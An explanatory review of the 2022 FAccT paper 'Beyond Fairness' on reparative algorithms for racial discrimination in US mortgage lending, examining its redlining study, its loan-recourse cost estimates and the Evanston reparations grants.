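# Reparative Algorithms for Housing Discrimination: The 2022 Paper by Wonyoung So, Catherine D'Ignazio and Co-authors

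## Why the authors want repair instead of fairness

*Beyond Fairness* is a paper on mortgage lending and racial inequality in the United States. Wonyoung So, Pranay Lohia, Rakesh Pimplikar, A.E. Hosoi and Catherine D'Ignazio presented it in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argue that a lending algorithm can pass the usual fairness tests and still carry past housing discrimination into new decisions, because the tests take today's unequal wealth as given. They would rather use algorithms to measure the harm behind that inequality and work out what redress would take. One of their two studies estimates how low government grades in the 1930s affected neighborhoods. The other estimates the cost of the help that rejected Black borrowers would need to get a mortgage on good terms.

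So and D'Ignazio wrote the paper in MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning. D'Ignazio, the last author, advised So's dissertation, *Reparative Urban Science* (2025), which develops the same ideas further. Hosoi worked at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, Lohia at Microsoft and Pimplikar at IBM Research, both in India. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the research with an exploratory award.

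### Two ratios and the history behind them

A mortgage lender weighs an applicant's credit history and two ratios. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the property, so a larger down payment lowers it. If the borrower stops paying, the lender recovers its money by selling the house, and a low ratio means the sale can cover the loan even if the price has fallen somewhat. The debt-to-income ratio is the borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.

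Conventional loans typically require 20% down, according to So and colleagues, though the average loan-to-value ratio in their data on conventional loans is about 82%, so many buyers put down less. Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that covers the lender's loss if the borrower defaults, require only 3.5% down. Strong applicants can get a prime loan, which the paper defines as one whose interest rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate.

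Black applicants start behind on both ratios. In the 2020 records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), they had less money for down payments than White applicants and carried heavier debt payments. Wonyoung So and colleagues trace these gaps to a long history. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, the government gave more than 240 million acres to settlers, most of them White. Congress designed the Southern Homestead Act of 1866 to help freed people, but it gave them little because much of the land was unfit for farming, many could not afford the application fee, and White neighbors used violence against Black claimants.

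In the 1930s the federal government began to influence who could get a mortgage. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) mapped cities and graded neighborhoods from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous"). The FHA refused to insure mortgages in the neighborhoods where most Black people and immigrants lived, a practice called redlining. Black buyers also faced private discrimination. Racial covenants kept them out of White areas, and many who did buy homes had to accept predatory terms.

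The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racial discrimination in housing, and from the 1970s the Federal Housing Administration insured Black buyers' mortgages too. The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls what followed "predatory inclusion". Black families could now get loans, but on worse terms and mostly in segregated neighborhoods, where decades of disinvestment had left many houses in poor shape. Subprime lenders, who charge high rates to borrowers they class as risky, later targeted the same neighborhoods. After the 2008 crash, the homeownership gap between Black and White Americans was wider than before the Act.

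Many American families build wealth mainly by owning a home, and they pass that wealth on. Wonyoung So and colleagues cite research by Ellora Derenoncourt and others which found that the wealth gap between Black and White Americans narrowed for some fifty years after Emancipation, had almost stopped narrowing by 1950, and is due more to housing than to anything else. The paper gives median wealth in 2019 as $184,000 for White Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans. Its introduction presents a far starker pair of figures, $247,500 and $8, as an instance of the national gap, but these come from *The Color of Wealth in Boston*, a study of one city. The 2019 medians are a better guide to the national gap.

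### What fairness criteria ask for

Computer scientists have mostly responded to biased algorithms with fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions on an algorithm's decisions or errors across groups. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) describes three, following an earlier review of the field. The simplest bars the model from using race or a stand-in for it. The second, equal error rates, requires lenders to reject the same share of each group's applicants who would have repaid, and to accept the same share of those who would have defaulted. The third, calibration, requires scores to mean the same thing for every group. If the model gives a set of borrowers a 10% chance of default, one in ten of them should default, whether they are Black or White.

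These aims conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, the tool had labeled Black defendants "high risk" 1.9 times as often as White ones. Its maker replied, also correctly, that the tool met a different criterion, since a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

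Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such a conflict is close to unavoidable. In lending terms, they considered a model that gives each applicant a probability of default, and set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who will default have the same average score in both groups, and people who will repay also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the two groups default at equal rates or the data allow perfect prediction. They can hold together approximately only if one of those two cases is approximately true.

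A little algebra shows why. Suppose 10% of one group will default and 20% of the other. Let x be the average score of those who will repay and y the average score of those who will default, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its default rate:

- 0.1y + 0.9x = 0.1, so 1 − y = 9x
- 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2, so 1 − y = 4x

Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the model is certain about everyone and always right.

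So and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a conflict between accuracy and demographic parity. Demographic parity requires each group to have the same approval rate or the same average score, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from the conditions in their theorem. It does conflict with perfect accuracy when default rates differ between groups, but that follows without the theorem. The mistake matters little because the paper's main argument does not depend on the impossibility result.

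### How an accurate model passes the harm on

The authors argue that a lending model can be accurate and blind to race and still reject Black applicants more often, or charge them more, because of past policy. That policy cut Black families off from housing wealth. Family wealth helps determine the size of a down payment, and a small down payment raises the risk that the model computes. As a result, the families whom earlier policy shut out of ownership stay out.

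Suppose two hypothetical mortgage applicants each earn $6,000 a month, have the same credit history, $15,000 in savings and no other debts, and want to buy a $300,000 house. One applicant's parents bought a home in the 1950s with an FHA-insured loan and can now give their child $45,000. The other's parents lived in a redlined neighborhood and rented.

| | With family help | Without family help |
|---|---|---|
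| Down payment | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Loan | $240,000 | $285,000 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 80% | 95% |
| Monthly payment (30 years at 6%) | $1,439 | $1,709 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 24% | 28% |

The lender's caution about the larger loan is reasonable. If house prices fall by a tenth, a sale would still cover the $240,000 loan but would fall $15,000 short of the larger one. Yet the two applicants have earned and saved the same amounts.

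The fairness criteria do not detect this. The model does not use race as an input. A strict ban on stand-ins for race might also exclude the loan-to-value ratio, but the lender would then lose its main measure of security. If loans at 95% of a home's value default more often than loans at 80%, and do so equally for Black and White borrowers, the scores can be perfectly calibrated. A lender could also adjust its cutoffs until error rates matched without changing either applicant's down payment. Even a model that predicted every default correctly would satisfy all three of Kleinberg's conditions and still reject more Black applicants, if lack of family money does make default more likely.

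That last point comes from Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. Writing about risk scores in criminal courts, he argued that differences in base rates between groups are "themselves the product of discrimination", so a perfectly accurate score would still work against Black people. Wonyoung So and colleagues apply this reasoning to research on online lenders whose algorithms approved White and non-White applicants at equal rates once the researchers controlled for the two ratios and similar traits. The same research found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than similar White borrowers. The finding on approvals is real, but it doesn't account for how the ratios came to differ between groups.

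The paper calls the problem historical bias, a term from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). They define it as bias that arises even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled, because the world the data describe leads a model to unwanted results. They distinguish it from faults that better data can fix. An engineer whose smile detector fails on women can collect more pictures of women, but more records of Black mortgage applicants would only describe the same gap in down payments more precisely.

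Methods for cleaning data have the same limit. MIT's *Fighting discrimination in mortgage lending* describes a technique that sharply reduced discrimination in a model's predictions while keeping its accuracy high. The technique is useful where past loan officers turned down Black applicants they would have accepted if the applicants had been White, but it does not help the applicant at 95%.

Suresh and Guttag call historical bias a normative concern. No statistical test can detect it, because someone has to judge that the state of the world is wrong. The arithmetic of the example also applies to a White applicant whose parents had nothing to give, so the case for reparation to Black borrowers in particular depends on the claim that public policy produced much of the gap, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

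### A narrower kind of reparative algorithm

In 2021, Davis and colleagues, two sociologists and a computer scientist, proposed that designers stop aiming for fairness and instead build algorithms that direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically denied them. They called this algorithmic reparation, and Davis and Williams later wrote a book about it, *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026).

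*Algorithmic Reparation* gives examples of changing the decisions themselves. In 2014, Amazon built a recruiting tool that it later dropped. The tool was trained on ten years of mostly male hiring, and it marked women down even though it did not use gender directly. A reparative version would take gender into account and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. In the courts, a reparative tool might use a higher threshold for labeling Black defendants likely to reoffend.

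So and colleagues borrow the name and aim of *Algorithmic Reparation* but propose something more modest. Their reparative algorithms identify past harm or assess policies that would redress it, and they write that the main use is to support policy analysis. No lender has to change a decision. For the applicant whose loan is 95% of the home's value, a system in the spirit of *Algorithmic Reparation* might relax the cutoff. A reparative algorithm would instead calculate that $45,000 brings the loan down to 80% of the value, and leave a government to decide whether to pay. This avoids conflict with rules against using race in lending decisions, which stand in the way of race-specific cutoffs. It also means that the algorithm repairs nothing by itself, and So and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms alone cannot deliver reparations.

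This use of prediction software owes something to *Interventions over Predictions*, a 2017 paper on criminal justice by Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues. They argued that a judge can use a score based on fixed facts, such as age and past convictions, to decide whom not to release, but that the score gives little idea of what would lower the risk. They wanted machine learning to find factors that researchers could then test in a causal model, so that courts could choose treatment or support, and they warned against treating correlations as causes when choosing an intervention. The 2022 paper's study of neighborhood grades follows this advice fairly closely, with methods meant to estimate cause and effect. Its study of rejected borrowers follows it less well, because it looks for what would change a model's decision about a loan, which is not the same as what would make the borrower more likely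 to repay.

### If the risk is real

A lender can reply that the history is irrelevant. A loan at 95% of a house's value is riskier than one at 80%, whether the borrower is missing the $45,000 because of redlining or bad luck. A lender that charges too little for that risk loses money or passes the cost to other borrowers.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green 2022), published four months after the FAccT paper, calls this kind of reasoning the "fair contest response", which judges people only by how likely they are to do the thing being predicted. Green objects that it treats risk as a neutral fact about individuals when oppression helped to create it, and that it ignores how the decision affects them. In Green's main example, using a perfect risk score would still put more Black defendants in jail before trial, punishing them for conditions that others had imposed.

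This is only a partly convincing answer to a lender. Jail harms the person the court judges risky, but a mortgage can harm the person the lender approves, who may lose the house and the savings that went into it, so ignoring real risk would be a poor form of redress.

In their second study, So and colleagues leave the lending rule unchanged and use public grants to improve applications. A grant fills the gap in the down payment, so the lender holds a better-secured loan and can keep pricing risk as before. Green recommends the same general strategy of reducing the inequality that feeds into a decision instead of adjusting the decision.

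It is harder to say whether the new owners could keep up their payments. Wonyoung So and colleagues acknowledge that critics might expect another foreclosure crisis, because the help covers the purchase but not later payments. In response, they cite a 2011 study by Lei Ding and others, which they say found that subprime loan terms, not borrowers' individual traits, caused more foreclosures. This is one reason they count only prime loans as success. They also concede that employment, education and segregation could remain obstacles.

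The answer is partly convincing, because better terms do make a loan easier to repay. In the example, a $45,000 grant also cuts the monthly payment by $270. But it doesn't leave the buyer with any savings for a lost job or a broken boiler, while the applicant with wealthier parents can probably ask them for help again. The paper has no evidence on how such buyers would fare, because its model predicts who gets a prime loan, not who repays it.

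## What a D grade in the 1930s did to neighborhoods

The case for reparation needs evidence that public policy did lasting damage. In their first study, So and colleagues look for it by comparing how neighborhoods that HOLC graded D and similar nearby neighborhoods with better grades fared between 1940 and 2016.

### How the comparison works

The University of Richmond's Digital Scholarship Lab turned HOLC's paper maps into digital boundaries. So, D'Ignazio and their colleagues combined these with census figures for each decade from 1940 to 2010 and survey estimates for 2016. Census figures cover whole tracts, whose borders don't follow HOLC's lines, so the researchers split each tract's figures in proportion to its overlap with HOLC's neighborhoods.

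D neighborhoods had lower rents and cheaper houses before anyone graded them. Simply comparing them with the rest of the city would therefore count those earlier differences as effects of the grade. Wonyoung So and colleagues instead compared each D neighborhood with up to 100 of the nearest neighborhoods with other grades, all within 15 km. For a D neighborhood in Boston, these include parts of Cambridge and Brookline.

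They then refined the comparison with propensity scores, which are the estimated probabilities that neighborhoods with certain traits would receive a D. The traits were population, density, the White share of residents, segregation, median rent and the age of the buildings. If two neighborhoods had traits that made a D 70% likely and only one received it, the neighborhood without the D gives a reasonable idea of how the D-graded one would have developed with a better grade, provided the traits cover everything that matters.

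So, D'Ignazio and their co-authors used the propensity scores in two ways. Matching pairs D neighborhoods with others that have similar scores. Weighting keeps all the comparison neighborhoods but counts those that resemble D neighborhoods more heavily. If p is the propensity score, the usual weight is p/(1 − p), so a comparison neighborhood with an 80% chance of a D counts four times and one with a 20% chance counts a quarter. The researchers trimmed the most extreme weights so that a few unusual neighborhoods could not determine the result.

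Both methods estimate the average treatment effect on the treated, which is the average difference between how the D neighborhoods did and how they would have done with another grade.

### Homeownership

In 1940, non-White homeownership differed only slightly between D neighborhoods and the comparison group, but after the Fair Housing Act of 1968 it was about 10 percentage points higher in D neighborhoods. So and colleagues see this as what Taylor calls predatory inclusion, with the new lending concentrated in segregated areas. They attribute a later fall to the foreclosure crisis, which they say hit owners in D neighborhoods harder.

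It is unclear whether the 10 points refer to the share of non-White households that own their home or to non-White owners as a share of all households. The variable's label and its average of 44% fit the first meaning. But the paper also gives a rate of only 1.1% when redlining began, which is implausibly low for the first meaning but plausible for the second, since few residents of the mapped neighborhoods were non-White.

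Under the first meaning, a non-White family in a D neighborhood was more likely to own its home than a non-White family elsewhere, which does not show that lenders steered buyers into segregated areas. Under the second, the 10 points could simply mean that more non-White people lived in D neighborhoods. Neither measure includes the loan terms that made the inclusion predatory. Taylor's history is better evidence of predatory inclusion than this estimate.

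### Home values and returns

Homes in D neighborhoods were worth less than comparison homes throughout the period. The gap leveled off somewhat in the 1970s, then grew until about 2000, narrowed in the 2000s and had widened sharply by 2016. Wonyoung So and co-authors suggest that the Fair Housing Act may explain the leveling off, subprime lending the narrowing, and the foreclosure crisis the widening that followed.

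The third outcome is the return from buying a home and holding it for ten years. In the 1940s it was lower in D neighborhoods by 0.16 with matching and 0.20 with weighting. After the Fair Housing Act the gap closed, and until the 2000s returns in D neighborhoods were mostly higher than elsewhere. Wonyoung So and colleagues attribute the higher returns to gentrification and predatory lending. After the foreclosure crisis, returns in D neighborhoods again fell below those elsewhere, and by 2016 the gap was about as large as before the Act.

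D neighborhoods could have better returns while their homes fell further behind in value because returns are percentages and the value gap is in dollars. If one home goes from $50,000 to $80,000 and another from $100,000 to $150,000, the cheaper one has gained 60% against 50%, yet the gap between them has grown from $50,000 to $70,000. The widening of the gap before 2000 is therefore weak evidence that D neighborhoods were doing worse.

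Another problem is that the return formula in the paper's appendix divides a home's gain by its later value, when a return is normally a share of the purchase price. A home that rises from $100,000 to $150,000 therefore has a return of 33% instead of 50%. The table shows what a gap of 0.20 in returns calculated this way would mean for two hypothetical homes.

| | Comparison home | Home in a D neighborhood |
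|---|---|---|
| Value at purchase | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value ten years later | $150,000 | $115,400 |
| Gain as a share of later value | 33% | 13% |
| Gain as a share of purchase price | 50% | 15% |

The authors interpret the 0.20 as a loss of 20% of the money invested, relative to a comparison home. That is wrong if they calculated returns as the appendix describes. In this example, the buyer in the D neighborhood makes a profit, but it is smaller than the other buyer's by 35% of the purchase price.

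The formula also exaggerates losses. A home that falls from $100,000 to $50,000 gets a return of −100%. Gaps from years of falling prices therefore look larger than equal gaps from years of rising prices, so comparing 2016 with the 1940s is unsafe. The last interval is also shorter than the others. The appendix notes that the data depart from ten-year steps at the end. If the 2016 return starts from the 2010 census, it covers only six years, all after the crash.

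The study estimates a difference for each census year, and the researchers explain the changes over time using events they know from other research. They have no data on FHA insurance, subprime loans or gentrification. The return gap closed after 1968, but Congress also passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) mention other forces that reshaped the same neighborhoods, including highways, urban renewal, public housing and the riots of the 1960s.

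### Whether the grade was the cause

HOLC drew its maps between 1935 and 1940, but the traits used to calculate the propensity scores date from 1940. This could bias the results in either direction. If the grades had already begun to change neighborhoods, matching on 1940 rents and racial makeup removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, found that by 1940 a D grade had already lowered property values and moderately raised the Black share of residents.

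Matching on a single year ignores trends. Two neighborhoods can have the same rent in 1940 even if one is stable and the other has been declining for twenty years. Aaronson and colleagues found diverging trends when they compared narrow strips on either side of the borders between C and D areas. The Black share was already 2.6 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910, and the gap had grown to 6.2 points by 1930.

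Home values were lower in D neighborhoods when the study period began in 1940, and the authors did not match neighborhoods on home values. The study reports the gap in each year, not how much it had changed since before the maps. Any earlier difference that the six matching traits don't capture is therefore counted as an effect of the grade.

A study of Birmingham, Alabama, suggests how large such differences could be. In *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, Cragun and Barnett (2025) compared nearby city blocks on opposite sides of HOLC borders. In 1940, households on the lower-graded blocks were already about 10 percentage points less likely to own their homes. Cragun and Barnett treat 1940 as too early for the maps to have had much effect, and conclude that studies of this kind severely overstate the harm when they use only modern data. Some of the gap may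 be an early effect of the grades, as Hynsjö and Perdoni's results suggest, but 10 points would be a large effect for maps that were at most five years old.

Another flaw is that the comparison group includes C neighborhoods, which seem to have been harmed by their grade too. The comparison therefore probably understates the damage from a D. Aaronson and colleagues found that C areas fell behind neighboring B areas in homeownership, by about 5.5 percentage points in 1950 and 7 to 8 points from 1990 to 2010.

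So and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out unmeasured differences, because historical data are scarce. They present the study as support for other research on the racial wealth gap and do not claim that it proves the causal link by itself. The case for that link therefore depends largely on the other research, which is divided.

### The dispute over the maps

HOLC had finished its own lending before it could use the maps, so the grades could harm neighborhoods only if the FHA or private lenders used them. The FHA certainly received copies of the maps, but historians disagree about who else saw them. Amy Hillier of the University of Pennsylvania found that HOLC's parent agency kept the maps confidential and allowed only 50 or 60 copies of each. Others reply that the agency spread its appraisal methods throughout the industry, and that thousands of local real estate professionals helped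 make the maps.

The FHA may not have needed HOLC's maps. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that the FHA was avoiding poor urban neighborhoods, where most Black city dwellers lived, before HOLC mapped them, and that where it insured mortgages changed little afterwards. The FHA had its own block-level data and its own maps. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) describes FHA maps of Kenosha and Racine in Wisconsin, dated 1934, that already used the four colors now associated with HOLC.

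HOLC itself lent widely in the areas it would later color red. Hillier found that 60% of its loans in Philadelphia went to Black neighborhoods and other red-shaded areas, according to History News Network.

In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2020) studied how HOLC's staff and local consultants assigned grades. They estimate that racial bias in the grading explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D-graded zones. Most of these households were there because decades of earlier discrimination had pushed them into poor districts. In *Legacies of Institutionalized Redlining*, Xu (2022) compared HOLC's map of Chicago with the FHA's and, according to Cragun and Barnett, attributed the long-run disparities to the FHA.

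Aaronson and colleagues found that the maps did lasting harm, and their design is more convincing than the 2022 paper's. The two sides of a C–D border had differed before the maps, so the researchers compared the real borders with imaginary ones, drawn on a grid through areas where HOLC had given both sides the same grade. They weighted the imaginary borders so that the differences between the two sides from 1910 to 1930 resembled those at the real borders. In 1930 the Black share was about 6 points higher on the D side of the real borders, and about 5 points higher on the corresponding side of the imaginary ones. By 1970 the gap had grown to 11 points at the real borders and disappeared at the imaginary ones.

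The 1930s maps account for an estimated 40% of the gap in house values between C and D neighborhoods from 1950 to 1980, and for an estimated 15 to 30% of the gaps in homeownership and in the Black share of residents.

HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues could compare mapped cities just above that cutoff with unmapped cities just below it. Average homeownership rose from 48% in 1930 to 55% in 1980 in the 27 mapped cities, and from 46% to 58% in the 26 unmapped ones. HOLC's local experts may have been good at predicting which streets would decline, but that would not explain why the mapped cities as a whole fell behind. The sample is small, though, and all of the cities are small.

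Hynsjö and Perdoni used the same cutoff differently. They trained an algorithm on HOLC's maps and used it to grade neighborhoods in cities too small for HOLC to map. On mapped neighborhoods left out of the training data, it matched HOLC's grade more than 90% of the time. They then compared real D neighborhoods with ones that would probably have received a D. The real ones had lower property values until the early 1980s, but Hynsjö and Perdoni detected no effect in present-day cities. They know of no evidence that the FHA behaved differently on either side of the cutoff, so its own redlining should not explain the result. They place their findings between the two camps, concluding that the maps made existing disadvantage worse in particular neighborhoods for a limited time.

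The evidence seems to show that the FHA's exclusion of Black neighborhoods did not depend on HOLC, but that the maps probably added to the damage until about 1980. The evidence that the maps still have effects today is weaker. In *Historical Redlining and Disparities in Neighborhood Violence*, Mello and Cho (2026) found that gun violence still changes sharply at HOLC borders, and estimated that redlining explains 5% of today's group disparities in exposure to gun violence. The Birmingham results are a reason to be cautious about any such border comparison.

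This work also offers little support for the sharp widening of the home-value gap in 2016. At the C–D borders that Aaronson and colleagues studied, houses on the D side were worth roughly a quarter less in 1980 but under 3% less in 2010.

### Maps as a record of attitudes

So and colleagues respond to the dispute by using the grades as a proxy for how officials and real estate professionals saw neighborhoods in the late 1930s. They cite the historians LaDale Winling and Todd Michney, who found close ties between HOLC and the FHA, both of which drew on academic networks steeped in scientific racism and eugenics. On this view, it matters less whether lenders ever had a HOLC map. Governments and investors had a chance to undo the disinvestment in the decades after 1940, and the study tracks whether D neighborhoods recovered.

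This is a sensible use of the maps, but it changes what the results mean. According to *The HOLC Maps*, real estate professionals judged neighborhoods by income and housing quality as well as race. If a D stands for all of those judgments, the estimates describe how neighborhoods with a bad reputation fared, and part of that reputation came from real poverty and worn-out buildings. The paper still refers to the effect of receiving a D grade, a stronger claim than the proxy can support.

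The proxy also leaves out many places that discrimination harmed. Climate and Community's *Lessons from the study of redlining and health for green housing investment* points out that HOLC did not give a D to most of the segregated, majority-Black neighborhoods where life expectancy is lowest today.

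## What it would cost to reverse loan rejections

In their second study, So and colleagues estimate the cost of the help that rejected Black applicants would need to get a prime loan. They use the same method to test a reparations program in Evanston, Illinois.

### How the calculation works

The researchers took 3,104,084 applications for conventional mortgages and 826,231 for FHA mortgages from the 2020 HMDA records, leaving out second mortgages. They then trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability that an applicant gets a prime loan. The model multiplies each feature of an application by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into that probability. Applicants who could borrow only at a high rate therefore count as rejected, as do those whom every lender would turn away. Among FHA applicants, high rates were more common than denials. Lenders approved 97% of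 the FHA applications in the data, but 21% were subprime.

The inputs include income, loan size and term, property value, the loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios, and several facts about the neighborhood. Wonyoung So and colleagues left out race and gender because lenders are usually not allowed to use them. But they kept the minority share of the local population, which is a partial stand-in for race in segregated cities.

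To find out what would reverse a rejection, they used actionable recourse, a method from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Its original purpose was to tell rejected people what they could change to be accepted. For a person with features x whom the model f rejects, it solves this problem:

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

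Here, a is a set of changes to the person's features, +1 means acceptance, and A(x) contains the changes possible for that person. For example, it can include paying off a credit card but not becoming younger. The cost function measures how hard each change is. If no change in A(x) reverses the decision, the person has no recourse under that model.

Wonyoung So, Catherine D'Ignazio and their co-authors allowed only the two ratios to change, and only downwards. They reason that a government can add to a down payment or help with debts, but a housing program cannot change an applicant's income, the loan term or the value of the property.

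In the paper's example, a borrower wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home, and the method recommends cutting the loan-to-value ratio from 85% to 80%, which takes $5,000. The model's weights determine the size of the cut. Suppose the model accepts anyone whose weighted total is at least zero, this borrower's total is −0.5, and each percentage point off the ratio adds 0.1. The ratio then has to fall by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 points.

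The ready-made cost functions from Ustun and colleagues measure how many percentiles a person has to move within the population, not how many dollars the move takes, so the change with the lowest score may not be the least expensive for a government. The 2022 paper does not name the cost function it used, and describes converting the recommended changes into dollars afterwards.

The method also changes one ratio while holding everything else fixed. A real grant cannot change one ratio alone, because money toward the down payment shrinks the loan, which also lowers the debt-to-income ratio.

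### The national estimates

| | Conventional loans | FHA loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers the model rejected | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Reversible by lowering a ratio | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Not reversible | 2,802 | 7,918 |
| Down payment help, total | $891 million | None |
| Down payment help, average | $41,256 | None |
| Debt relief, total per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Debt relief, average per month | $205 | $578 |

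According to the paper, a rejected conventional borrower needs on average $41,256 for the down payment and $205 a month for debts. The totals strongly suggest that nearly everyone needed one kind of help or the other, but not both. Dividing the $891 million total for down payments by $41,256 gives about 21,600 people, and dividing the $3.6 million total for debts by $205 gives about 17,600. Together that is roughly 39,200, almost exactly the 39,028 whose rejections were reversible. The paper does not report the two groups separately, so this is an inference from rounded totals.

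For FHA loans, the researchers found no rejection that a larger down payment would reverse. They attribute this to the low minimum down payment of 3.5%. A more likely reason is that FHA borrowers' down payments vary too little for the model to estimate the effect of a larger one. Their average loan-to-value ratio was 96.7%, close to the 96.5% that the minimum down payment produces.

The monthly estimates don't specify how long debt relief would last. Five years of relief for FHA borrowers would cost about $1.6 billion, far more than all the down payment help for conventional borrowers. Wonyoung So and colleagues give the example of a borrower who pays $200 a month on a $40,000 car loan. Covering those payments for a year would cost $2,400 and leave most of the debt in place. The researchers could not calculate the cost of paying off the debts in full because HMDA records include only the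 debt-to-income ratio, not the debts themselves.

All of these sums cover people who applied in a single year. A permanent program would face a new group of applicants every year.

### The test of Evanston's grants

Evanston, a suburb of Chicago with about 76,000 residents, started the first reparations program of its kind in the United States in 2021. It offers $25,000 per person. Wonyoung So and colleagues tested whether that sum would be enough for Black borrowers in Cook County, which includes Evanston and Chicago. Of 1,843 whom the model rejected for a conventional loan, 500 (27.1%) would get a prime loan if they added the $25,000 to their down payment. The average amount needed was $33,289. Of 2,266 whom the model rejected for an FHA loan, 1,513 (about two thirds) would succeed if they spent the money on debt payments over two years. So and colleagues suggest that Evanston might need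 to offer larger grants, and that local lenders could change how they calculate the debt-to-income ratio for people in the program.

The conventional result probably understates what $25,000 could do. If Cook County resembles the country, nearly half of the borrowers with reversible rejections needed debt relief, and a larger down payment would not have helped them. They needed an average of $173 a month, which $25,000 would cover for twelve years.

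The FHA result depends heavily on the two-year limit. Over two years the grant comes to $1,042 a month, but over five it comes to $417, less than the $591 that the average FHA borrower in the county needed. A mortgage usually lasts much longer than either period. Once the help ends, the borrower must again make the old debt payments on top of the new mortgage payments, which adds to the risk of default.

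When the paper appeared, Evanston's rules did not let recipients use the grant to pay off a car loan. They could spend it on home improvements, an existing mortgage, or the down payment and closing costs of a home in Evanston, according to HUD User's *Evanston Addresses Housing With the Nation’s First Local Reparations Program*. The committee in charge had considered cash payments but rejected them because recipients would have owed state and federal tax.

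Three groups can apply:

- Black residents who lived in Evanston as adults between 1919 and 1969, whom the program calls "ancestors"
- their adult descendants
- adults of any race who can prove that they suffered housing discrimination in the city after 1969

The 2022 paper ends the first period in 1968, but Evanston ends it in 1969, when the city banned housing discrimination. Evanston began with housing because its early zoning ordinances were the clearest evidence of its part in the harm, according to the City of Evanston's *Evanston Local Reparations*.

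More than 600 people applied in the first six weeks. The committee verified 122 ancestors and chose 16 of them at random, which used up the initial $400,000 budget. The city had expected a 3% tax on cannabis sales to raise about $1 million a year, but the tax has brought in closer to $100,000, according to The Daily Northwestern (2026). In 2022 the city committed another $10 million from its tax on real estate sales, which now provides most of the money.

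In March 2023 the city added a cash option, and recipients have strongly preferred it. The Daily Northwestern (2024) reported that by November 2024 staff had met with 73 eligible descendants, of whom 70 took cash and six took help with home improvements, with some splitting the money between the two. Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump's DOJ asks judge to halt first reparations program in U.S. history* that by June 2026 Evanston had paid out more than $7 million of the $20 million it has set aside and faced a constitutional challenge.

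The test of mortgage access therefore covers only a small part of what the program does. The youngest ancestors were about 70 when the program began, and many of them probably needed home repairs more than a new mortgage. But Evanston also lists higher Black homeownership among its goals, and renters who want to buy would find it useful to know that $25,000 may not be enough.

### Whether the model resembles a lender

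The rejections in this study are the model's predictions, not lenders' decisions. The paper never reports how often the two agree, and its descriptive statistics give reason for doubt. Lenders approved 96% of the conventional applications, and about 4% were subprime, so only about 8% of all applicants failed to get a prime loan. Yet the model predicted rejection for about 31% of Black applicants. Unless Black applicants failed to get a prime loan nearly four times as often as applicants in general, the model predicted rejection for many people who got one and needed no help. The discrepancy is smaller for FHA loans, where about 24% of all applicants failed to get a prime loan and the model predicted rejection for about 42% of Black applicants.

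A reader would need to know how many Black applicants the model wrongly rejected and how many it wrongly accepted. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because a model that predicted a prime loan for every conventional applicant would be right about 92% of the time.

The results also depend on the model's cutoff for approving a loan. A logistic regression with an ordinary 50% cutoff would probably reject very few people in data where 92% of applications succeed. The researchers may have given failed applications extra weight or used a stricter cutoff, but they don't mention either in the paper. With a stricter cutoff, more people need help and each of them needs more.

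Wonyoung So and colleagues acknowledge that every lender has its own algorithm and that real results would vary. An experiment by Ustun and colleagues suggests that they could vary a lot. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, they trained several versions of a model, with different penalties for using more features. The error rate barely changed. But among rejected people who could reverse the decision by changing their features, the median person had to move some feature by at least 20 percentiles under one version and 39 under another. If lenders' models differ as much, one lender might accept a borrower after a modest grant, while another with an equally accurate model might require a much larger one.

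### The missing credit scores

Public HMDA records do not include credit scores or histories. The authors concede that this affects the model's accuracy, but point out that a housing program could not directly change a credit history anyway. That makes the omission worse, because a grant may not reverse a rejection caused by bad credit history. Some of the 39,028 cases counted as "reversible" may therefore be irreversible, like the other 2,802. In the credit card experiment, some people had no recourse because the model used a permanent record of whether they had ever defaulted.

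Leaving out credit scores can also distort the weights on the two ratios. Suppose lenders looked only at credit scores, and people with low scores tended to have small down payments. In a model without the scores, small down payments would appear to cause rejections, but grants to increase them would not reverse any. Real lenders also consider down payments, so the distortion is less extreme, but it probably makes the required grants look too small.

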